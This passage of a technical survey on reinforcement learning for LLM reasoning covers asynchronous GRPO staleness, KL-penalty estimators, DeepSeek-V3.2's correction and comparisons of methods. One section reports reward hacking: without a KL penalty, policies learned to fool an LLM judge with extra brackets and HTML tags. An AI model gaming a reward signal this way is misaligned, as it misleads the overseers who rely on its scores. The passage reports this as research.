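*DORA* (2026), on an asynchronous training system, reports that answers one version old are as good as fresh ones when the problems are equally difficult. Across all problems, 55.6% of the older answers were right, compared with 58.9% of the fresh ones. The older answers came more often from hard problems, which take longer to answer, and long answers are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. The result doesn't show that training on older answers works equally well, which depends on how far the current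 policy has moved.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, using GRPO without any extra correction for staleness. They sent new weights to the sampler only every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows how many updates the models completed at each interval before their rewards collapsed. The counts were identical for the two models.

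| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 |

Collapse depended on the product of the learning rate and the interval, which roughly measures how far the policy moves between sampler updates. Runs with a product of up to $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ were stable, and runs with a product of $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. A developer who doubles the interval would therefore have to halve the learning rate, which could offset some of the time that asynchronous generation saves.

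Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect the timing. They collapsed once the learning rate times the number of updates reached $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the sampler received new weights, so the times are approximate, but three random seeds gave the same results for the larger model at an interval of 32. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same pattern, but collapsed at twice that value. Lowering the learning rate can thus delay a collapse without preventing it, and a run that is still improving after 200 updates may still collapse later.

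The limits themselves don't carry over to other systems. R1-Zero made 16 updates per round at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The product of those two numbers is nearly twenty times the highest that stayed stable in Song and colleagues' tests, yet R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Apple's engineers typically load new weights into the sampler every 16 versions and accept answers up to 32 versions old. They report good results but don't compare these settings with training on fresh data.

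*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) reports the most extreme test, with 1,024 updates from each batch. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training stayed stable but levelled off early, because clipping removed more and more tokens. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

They traced the collapse to wrong answers. After many updates, some token in a wrong answer becomes extremely unlikely, with a ratio below one in 10,000. That token's own weight is then tiny, so it does little harm. The harm comes from the tokens after it, which the current policy would almost never reach. Their own ratios can still be near 1, so GRPO continues to push them down at full strength. Removing only the very unlikely tokens from the update didn't prevent collapse, but removing the tokens that followed them did. This is the most damaging form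 of the weakness in token ratios, and it gives a reason for DeepSeek-V3.2 to mask stale wrong answers but not right ones.

Their method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clipping range and drops a wrong answer entirely once any of its tokens falls below that threshold. It needed four rounds of generation for 4,096 updates, while GRPO with four updates per batch needed 1,024. On mathematics benchmarks, it matched or beat GRPO's average accuracy for four of five models and cut total training time by a factor of 1.5 on average. Generating answers in a few large rounds saves time because the system switches less often between sampling and training, and the sampler can use memory that the trainer would otherwise occupy.

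*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that policies improved more slowly at first when the trainer accepted older answers. It separates the delay while the model writes an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Controlling staleness using this distinction improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks compared with accepting every answer, and kept the speed of asynchronous training.

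## DeepSeek-V3.2 and the KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over many batches, which clipping and masking do not. Many developers who train with checkers dropped the penalty in 2025. DeepSeek kept it in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, but corrected its formula and varied its strength by type of task.

### What the penalty is for

The penalty originally kept the policy close to text that a learned reward model could score reliably. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the penalty loses this purpose when a program can verify the answer, and then only holds back learning.

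*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports relevant experiments with two small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K. The reward for correctness came either from a fixed rule or from a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

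| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When the judge supplied the reward and there was no KL penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than it started. Policies trained without the penalty had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. When the rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model.

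The last column shows results for a different restraint, a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. It steers training toward solutions whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. This penalty did best in all four cases and needs no reference model, so the KL penalty may not be the best choice even where a policy needs restraint.

Zhao and colleagues' argument covers only the exploitation of reward errors. Developers also use the KL penalty for three purposes that a mathematics checker doesn't serve: keeping training stable, keeping the model's language readable, and preserving skills that the training problems don't exercise.

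### In the reward or in the loss

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so a token's advantage includes the penalties on all later tokens. GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss, where each token's penalty acts only on that token's probability.

DeepSeek objected that PPO's method also penalises length. Suppose $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ averages 0.01 per token. Over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 100, so a coefficient of 0.05 gives a penalty of 5, five times the reward for a right answer. A coefficient of 0.001 reduces the penalty to 0.1, but a long right answer still receives less reward than a short one.

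PPO penalises long answers more because the divergence between two distributions over whole answers is a sum over tokens. Any method that correctly penalises this divergence must do the same. GRPO's penalty has a different objective, which arguably suits reasoning models better.

### Three estimates of the divergence

Trainers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. For one such token, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. John Schulman described three estimators in a 2020 blog post:

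$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

The first estimator, $k_1$, is the log-ratio from the definition. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a single token even though a KL divergence never is. The second, $k_2$, is never negative but is slightly biased. The third, $k_3$, which GRPO uses, adds $u - 1$ to the first. Under the policy, $u$ averages $\sum \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$, so the added term leaves the average unchanged, but it usually cancels much of the noise.

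Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The policy gives A probability 0.8 and B 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is $0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4 \approx 0.193$.

| Estimator | If the policy samples A | If it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | $-0.916$ | 0.193 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the right average, and the standard deviation of $k_3$ is only about a third as large.

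### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an accurate estimate of the value doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. The average of an estimator $k$ depends on the parameters in two ways, because they determine both the value of $k$ and how often the policy samples each token. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta].$$

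When $k$ is in the loss, the software differentiates the sampled values and computes only the first term, whereas putting $k$ in the reward gives only the second term, through the policy gradient.

In the two-token example, let $z$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B. Raising $z$ makes A more likely and moves the policy further from the reference model. The true gradient of the divergence with respect to $z$ is 0.222, so the penalty should push $z$ down.

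| Estimator | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.222 |
| $k_2$ | 0.222 | $-0.049$ |
| $k_3$ | 0.300 | $-0.078$ |

$k_1$ has no effect on average in the loss, for the same reason that a baseline cancels out of the policy gradient, but it gives exactly the right gradient in the reward. $k_2$ is a biased estimator, but it gives the right gradient in the loss. $k_3$ has the wrong sign in the reward, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model.

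GRPO's choice, $k_3$ in the loss, gives a gradient with the right sign but the wrong size. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this gradient is, on average, that of the reversed divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. They call this regularising effect "completely incidental", because it comes entirely from the noise-reducing term $u - 1$. Doubling that term would leave the average KL estimate unchanged but double the average gradient.

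Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the reference model, but they lead to different policies when combined with a reward. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ under the intended penalty and to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/(c - r)$ under the reversed one, where $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If each answer is treated as a single choice and the reference model is right 25% of the time, then with $\beta = 0.04$ the optimal success rate is practically 100% under the intended penalty and 97% under the reversed one. With $\beta = 0.001$, the reversed penalty allows 99.9%, so the distinction matters less with the small coefficients that became common later.

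### The four versions in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss. They used leave-one-out baselines and only fresh answers. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient from 0.05 to 1, as expected from a penalty with the wrong sign. With $k_1$ in the loss, the added noise made some runs unstable. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

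Of those two, $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than GRPO's $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which the models were not trained on. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

Part of this lead could come from weaker restraint on the policy. Lower coefficients worked better with both versions, and equal coefficients may not restrain the policy equally. The policy trained with $k_3$ in the loss stayed closer to the reference model, at least when Shah and colleagues measured the reversed divergence. They also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so the extra penalty on long answers hardly mattered. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward could do worse with answers of 30,000 tokens.

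### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction

GRPO's penalty has a second fault once the trainer makes more than one update per batch. The old policy sampled the tokens, but the estimators are meant for samples from the current one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies $k_3$ by the token's importance ratio $\rho_t$:

$$D_t = \rho_t\,(u_t - 1 - \log u_t).$$

This repairs both faults at once. The ratio reweights the old policy's tokens, and because it depends on $\theta$ itself, differentiating it restores the missing half of the gradient:

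$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta D_t &= \rho_t\,(u_t - 1 - \log u_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta + \rho_t\,(1 - u_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \\
&= -\rho_t \log u_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The terms in $u_t$ cancel and leave the log-ratio. The gradient therefore changes even on the first update, when every ratio is 1. In the two-token example, its average goes from 0.300 to the correct 0.222.

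DeepSeek was mainly concerned with tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference model. Suppose a token's probability was 0.1 under the reference model and is now 0.001, so that $u_t = 100$. The original penalty pushes this token up with weight $\beta(u_t - 1)$, which is 3.96 at $\beta = 0.04$. In the running example, the advantage of a right answer was only 1.73, so the penalty can push a single token harder than the reward does. With the log-ratio in place of $u_t - 1$, the weight is 0.18. If the old policy gave the token probability 0.01, the importance ratio is 0.1, which reduces the weight further to 0.018.

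DeepSeek says these oversized updates add noise, gradually degrade the model's answers and make training unstable. It doesn't report a comparison of training runs with and without the correction.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, also point out the missing importance weight and derive the same corrected estimate. Their full method scored up to six points higher than DAPO on AIME. It also changed the clipping and updated the reference model during training, so the corrected penalty may account for little of that gain.

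The corrected gradient is right for the divergence at one position, given the text before it, but it omits how a token affects the divergence at later positions. Tang and Munos show that this effect is part of the gradient for a whole answer. DeepSeek probably does not want to restore it, because it penalizes long answers.

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation in a single stage of reinforcement learning. It found that these areas benefited from different KL penalty strengths, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. This fits the difference Ackermann and colleagues found between rules and judges, since DeepSeek used a learned reward model for general tasks and rules for mathematics.

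### Smaller coefficients and moving references

DeepSeek had already reduced the KL coefficient from 0.04 in DeepSeekMath to 0.001 in R1, where it also replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO used no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the later models trained without one, and they list a Kimi model among those that kept it for stability.

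Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty over time, because each round of training can move the policy further and the next round measures KL divergence from the new reference. If every round reached its optimum, ten rounds with coefficient $\beta$ would lead to the same policy as one round with $\beta/10$. The ten rounds would take a different path, because each one keeps the policy fairly close to a recent version of itself.

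NVIDIA combined such resets with a very small coefficient in prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\beta$ set to 0.0001, using about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When validation scores stalled or fell, they copied the current policy into the reference model and cleared the optimiser's running averages. They reset the reference model because the penalty grows as the policy moves away from it and can come to dominate the loss. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since updated, says that ordinary training stalls for this reason after a few hundred steps.

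NVIDIA's model gained 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The resets restored progress after setbacks, including a sudden fall in the programming score at the end of the first stage. The KL penalty was active during that stage but did not prevent the fall. The team also changed the data, the rewards and the group size between later stages, so it is unclear how much of the final gain came from the resets.

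Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with lower coefficients, though only with learned reward models. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2% with a fixed reference model. No fixed coefficient matched the resets. The researchers attribute this to long training within each round, which led to solutions where the reward model was more accurate. But resets did no better than an ordinary penalty for two of three model sizes on a more general set of instructions. At three billion parameters, the win rates were 49.2% with resets and 52.8% without.

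### Learning speed and late decline

Removing the penalty often speeds up learning. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, and added a penalty because the model had started to produce repetitive nonsense. With a coefficient of 0.001, the reward levelled off, while the run without a penalty kept improving. The team then removed the penalty and limited the size of each gradient instead, which worked. Shah and colleagues also got their best result without a penalty when they used fresh answers to train a four-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs.

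*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that the KL penalty made little difference to the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with any of the three algorithms tested.

Removing the KL penalty can cause harm that appears only later in training or on other tasks. *APO* (2025) describes training a model that works with images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and reached a higher score on a visual reasoning test, but its score then fell. With the penalty, it improved more slowly and steadily, and it did better on general benchmarks throughout. This is the clearest evidence here that the penalty protects existing skills, though it comes from one model.

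A developer might therefore want the penalty at some times and not others, but researchers disagree on when. *KairosVL* (2026), on a model for time series, reports the best results with a penalty in the first of two training rounds and none in the second. That order lets the model explore more once it has learned the basics. Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FG-ExPO*, do roughly the opposite. They raise the penalty's coefficient when the model gets more of a batch right, which tends to happen as training goes on, and lower it when the model is failing. They reason that a struggling model needs to explore, while a successful one has more to preserve.

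With an eight-billion-parameter model, *FG-ExPO* solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 19 for GRPO. The average gain over six benchmarks was 2.66 points. But the method also chose prompts of medium difficulty more often, so the adaptive penalty may not be responsible for the gains.

### Collapse, stale data and mixed languages

In long runs, the penalty can slow entropy collapse. In NVIDIA's tests, entropy fell sharply early on without a penalty and stayed higher with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001. Raising the upper clipping limit also helped, as did an entropy bonus that switched on only when needed. NVIDIA combined the penalty with the higher clipping limit. The penalty isn't the only way to sustain entropy, since DAPO did so with a higher clipping limit and no penalty.

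NVIDIA's engineers suggest that dropping the penalty is safer when training starts from a base model, which has to change a lot, than from a model that already reasons well. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both started from base models. In *Aryabhata 2*, however, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, already a reasoning model, for about 6,000 steps without a penalty and improved its results on science examinations. They trained only 0.15% of its parameters and merged earlier checkpoints when progress stalled, either of which may have helped keep it stable. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) started from the same model as NVIDIA and set the penalty's coefficient to zero. They wanted the model to learn unfamiliar behaviour, such as answering almost immediately, which a pull toward the original model would have hindered. Their runs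 lasted only 90 steps, too short to test for late collapse.

The penalty has a clearer benefit when the data are stale. Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on Countdown with answers from model versions up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of 0.005 stabilised it with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. They saw the same pattern with a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics. None of the four forms of the penalty gives an exact gradient with stale data, so the penalty seems to help just by slowing the policy's movement. Masking stale answers or lowering the learning rate might work as well, but Shah and colleagues didn't compare these remedies.

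The evidence that the penalty keeps a model's language readable is weaker. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese even though DeepSeek trained it with a penalty. The penalty's coefficient was small and its reference model kept changing, so a stricter penalty might have prevented the mixing, but it would also have restricted the reasoning. For V3.2's reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek used a separate reward for keeping to one language. Excluding the same tokens in training that the sampler had excluded also helped keep the language consistent. These measures address language mixing directly, without tying the model to its earlier way of solving problems.

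### The memory saved

Dropping the KL penalty also removes the reference model. When there is no critic, this saves only a tenth of the memory that the policy and the reference model use together. It also saves one pass over every answer to compute the reference probabilities.

A separate reference model takes up a larger share of memory when a developer trains only adapters, a small set of added parameters. The policy then needs little memory for gradients and optimiser values, so the reference model can nearly double the total. Rastogi and colleagues trained adapters and said they dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit on their two accelerators. But adapters leave the original weights unchanged, so a trainer can switch the adapters off and compute the reference probabilities with the same copy of the model.

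## Direct comparisons of the methods

The KL penalty is one of several parts that developers combine freely, and two methods with different names may differ in only one of them. The table lists the parts of the main methods roughly as their developers proposed them, with a checker supplying the reward. The last row is ScaleRL, a recipe that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues built from parts of the others (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025).

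| Method | Baseline | Advantage divided by | Loss averaged over | Ratio and clipping | KL penalty | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic's prediction | often the batch's standard deviation | tokens, or each answer first | per token, 0.8–1.2 | in the reward | 3 |
| ReMax | greedy answer's reward | nothing | whole answers | none | in the reward | 2 |
| RLOO | mean of the other answers | nothing | whole answers | none | in the reward | 2 |
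| REINFORCE++ | mean of the batch | batch's standard deviation | as in PPO | as in PPO | in the reward | 2 |
| GRPO | group mean | group's standard deviation | each answer, then the group | per token, 0.8–1.2 | in the loss | 2 |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean | nothing | a fixed constant | per token, 0.8–1.2 | none | 1 |
| DAPO | group mean | group's standard deviation | all tokens in the group | per token, 0.8–1.28 | none | 1 |
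| GSPO | group mean | group's standard deviation | each answer, then the group | per answer, 0.9997–1.0004 | none | 1 |
| CISPO | group mean | group's standard deviation | all tokens in the group | per token, as a capped weight | none | 1 |
| ScaleRL | group mean | batch's standard deviation | all tokens in the group | as in CISPO | none | 1 |

RLOO's baseline and the full group mean give the same advantages up to a constant factor, so seven of the ten methods have practically the same baseline. Comparing two of those seven can show the effect of clipping or averaging, but not whether a baseline computed from a group is better than one from a critic or a whole batch.

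### The whole batch as a baseline

*REINFORCE++* (2025) proposes a method that drops the critic and compares each reward with the average over the entire training batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\text{batch})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{batch})}.$$

Suppose the running example is part of a batch in which half of all answers are right. The batch's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of $+1$ and wrong ones $-1$, compared with 1.73 and $-0.58$ under GRPO. A prompt in the same batch that the model solves nine times in ten gets the same two advantages.

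This baseline is simple and needs only one answer per prompt. According to the paper, the bias is negligible with about a thousand answers in the batch, because the mean and standard deviation hardly depend on any single answer. Dividing by the same number for all prompts also preserves their relative weights, whereas GRPO's per-prompt division gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

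The price is noise. Before the division, a batch mean of $b$ gives a one-answer gradient estimate an average squared length of

$$\big[\,p(1-p) + (p-b)^2\,\big]\,S,$$

where $S$ is the average squared length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. With $b = 0.5$ this is $0.25S$ on every prompt. At $p = 0.9$ a baseline equal to the success rate would give $0.09S$, so the batch mean leaves nearly three times as much. Groups with only wrong answers also stop being silent, because each answer in them gets $-1$. Xiong and colleagues had found that removing such groups was the most useful change to plain REINFORCE, so this may do harm. One variant of REINFORCE++ avoids both problems by subtracting the group mean first and using the batch only for the standard deviation, which is also how ScaleRL computes its advantages.

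### Small experiments that disagree

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. PPO reached the highest accuracy, followed by REINFORCE++ and then GRPO. But PPO was 138% slower than REINFORCE++, so REINFORCE++ could probably have made more than twice as many updates in the same time. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, warns that results from a single kind of puzzle may not carry over to mathematics or programming.

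The rewards may also have put GRPO at a disadvantage. An answer earned 2 if it was right, $-1.5$ if it was wrong and $-2$ if the program couldn't parse it, plus or minus 1 for its format. Suppose all eight answers to a puzzle are wrong and one of them is also unparseable. After dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of $-2.65$ and the other seven $+0.38$, so the update reinforces seven wrong answers. A group with seven right answers and one wrong one would get exactly the same advantages. With a batch baseline, all eight wrong answers would usually get negative advantages.

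The developers of AgentGym-RL, a framework for training agents that act over many turns, found the opposite order, with GRPO ahead of REINFORCE++.

Search-R1 trains a model to query a search engine while it reasons about a question. Its developers compared PPO and GRPO by training four Qwen2.5 models with each for up to 500 steps. They used $\lambda = 1$ for PPO and five answers per prompt for GRPO. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference exactly. The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets, in percent.

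| Model | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| 3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 32.5 |
| 7B, base | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 38.5 |

GRPO learned faster at first because PPO's critic needed time to become useful. Later in training, GRPO's reward could collapse, while PPO's stayed stable. After a collapse, the developers tested the last good checkpoint.

GRPO is about one point ahead in three rows, and PPO is eight points ahead in the other. A further experiment on the seven-billion-parameter base model helps explain the eight-point gap. Reducing GRPO's group from five answers to three raised its score to 36.3%, and using single answers, which turns the method into plain REINFORCE, raised it to 41.0%. Removing the group baseline thus recovered six of the eight points without adding a critic, so GRPO's low score probably reflects an unstable run more than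 the lack of a critic.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the number game Countdown with each of the three algorithms, then tested the trained models on other tasks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which are collections of reasoning and knowledge questions. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
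|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The half-point difference between PPO and GRPO is well within that. DAPO's lead is larger, but Lian got it with dynamic sampling switched off. Dynamic sampling had lengthened each step by more than 25% without improving accuracy. Lian suspects that it can remove all the right answers to a prompt, leaving the policy to learn from inferior ones. But DAPO as published discards only whole groups, so it never removes right answers from a mixed group. Mao and colleagues tested a larger model on Countdown itself and found that dynamic sampling added ten points.

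In March 2026, Carrino and colleagues studied which parts of GRPO's loss small models need. They removed the ratio, the clipping and the group baseline, and trained on the raw rewards. Average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks was 1.1 to 6.4 points lower than with GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 32.8% before training to 30.9% after.

Their evidence against clipping is weaker. The version without the ratio and clipping beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. If the two methods were equally good, that version would still win at least 17 of the 26 untied comparisons about 8% of the time, even with independent comparisons. These comparisons were not independent, because all 27 came from three pairs of training runs.

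### What a score on thirty problems can show

Many of the results in this field are scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and a tester samples $k$ attempts at each of $n$ problems. The standard error of the average score is then given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{nk}.$$

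The term with the variance of the $p_i$ comes from the choice of problems, since another year's competition might have suited the model better or worse. The other term comes from the randomness of the sampled answers and shrinks as the tester takes more attempts. If the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is 50%, the variance is $1/12$ and the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $1/6$. For 30 problems, the errors in percentage points are as follows.

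| Attempts per problem | Error from the answers | Error from the problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

When two models take the same test, much of the error from the choice of problems cancels, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. The error from sampling answers instead grows by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, to 10.5 points with one attempt per problem and 1.9 points with 32. About 95% of chance differences lie within two standard errors, so with one attempt, a gap of less than about 21 points could be luck. With 32 attempts, the threshold is nearly four points.

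By this standard, Open-Reasoner-Zero's 1.1-point lead over DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe is no evidence of a better method, and DAPO's three-point lead over the same recipe is only weak evidence. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is too large to be explained by this kind of luck.

These errors cover only the testing of a finished model. Training again with another random seed would produce a different model, and sampling more answers from the first model cannot show how much the two would differ.

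### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, ran the largest comparison described here, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training. They tested each model on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, with 16 answers per problem, and fitted a curve to the average score $R$ as a function of the computing time $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

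$R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL on an eight-billion-parameter model, the fit gave $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. According to this curve, the model makes 90% of its eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000.

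The curve is useful because it distinguishes methods that reach a higher final level from methods that only reach the same level sooner. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a longer run, it also closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

Khatri and colleagues started from GRPO with no KL penalty and a higher upper clipping limit. They changed one part at a time, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and combined the best choices into ScaleRL. They then varied the scale of training. The table shows the main results of both stages.

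| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the output layer in 32 bits | 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| Replace DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO | much higher | – |
| Leave silent groups out of the average | higher | – |
| Retire prompts once the model solves 90% of attempts | higher | – |
| Send new weights to the sampler continuously | similar | much faster |
| Divide by the group's or batch's standard deviation, or not at all | little difference | little difference |
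| Use 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per prompt, with the total fixed | 0.585 to 0.610 | little difference |
| Raise the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers | 0.610 to 0.645 | slower |
| Raise the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 to 0.645 | slower |
| Train Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.610 to 0.710 | – |

Three identical ScaleRL runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Random sampling of the 16,000 answers in each test contributes only about 0.003. Most of the variation therefore comes from the training runs and the curve fitting, so a bigger test would not remove it.

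Dividing by the standard deviation, which supporters of GRPO and Dr. GRPO disagree about, made almost no difference in this comparison. The number of answers per prompt also mattered little, as Gong and colleagues' error formula predicts.

Among the losses, CISPO finished slightly ahead of GSPO, and both were well ahead of DAPO. Khatri and colleagues then took the finished recipe, restored one old part at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, every version reached the same ceiling to within 0.02, including the one with DAPO's loss. DAPO was only slower, with an exponent $B$ of 1.77 against 2.01 for CISPO.

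A likely reason for the change is the 32-bit output layer, which the first comparison of losses did not include. The layer reduces the mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities, and Khatri and colleagues say it greatly helps the GRPO and DAPO losses. Qi and colleagues had similarly found that the differences between algorithms nearly disappeared when they switched to the more precise FP16 format.

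The short runs may also have given poor estimates of the ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the levelling-off typically comes late, long after most training runs have ended. A line that rises with the logarithm of the computing time fits shorter runs just as well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of computing time. On mathematics, both formulas gave reliable predictions up to about twice the computing time used for the fit, but predictions for programming and planning were less steady. When the logarithmic line, which has no ceiling, fits as well as the S-shaped curve, the data give little evidence of where the ceiling is, so the 16,000-hour runs are more trustworthy than the 4,000-hour ones.

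A better reason to prefer CISPO is that it is less sensitive to its clipping settings. Its results hardly changed when Khatri and colleagues set its cap to 4, 5 or 8, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its performance ceiling. GSPO worked poorly with the narrow clipping range that Zheng and colleagues had used and needed one about ten times as wide. It also diverged partway through several runs. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the eight-billion-parameter model but not for Scout.

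Every run in the ScaleRL study used the group mean as its baseline, so the study cannot show whether a critic or a batch baseline would have done better. The largest test of that question described here is Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO, in which the better method depended on the batch size.

### Why the results conflict

PPO's place in these rankings depends heavily on $\lambda$. Search-R1 and Xie and colleagues both set it to 1 and found PPO competitive or better, while DeepSeek used the common default of 0.95 and found PPO much worse than GRPO. Default settings can also hurt GRPO. Lian got the best accuracy with a KL coefficient of 0.0075 or 0.01, and clearly worse results with TRL's default of 0.04. Either method can therefore win a comparison that uses default settings.

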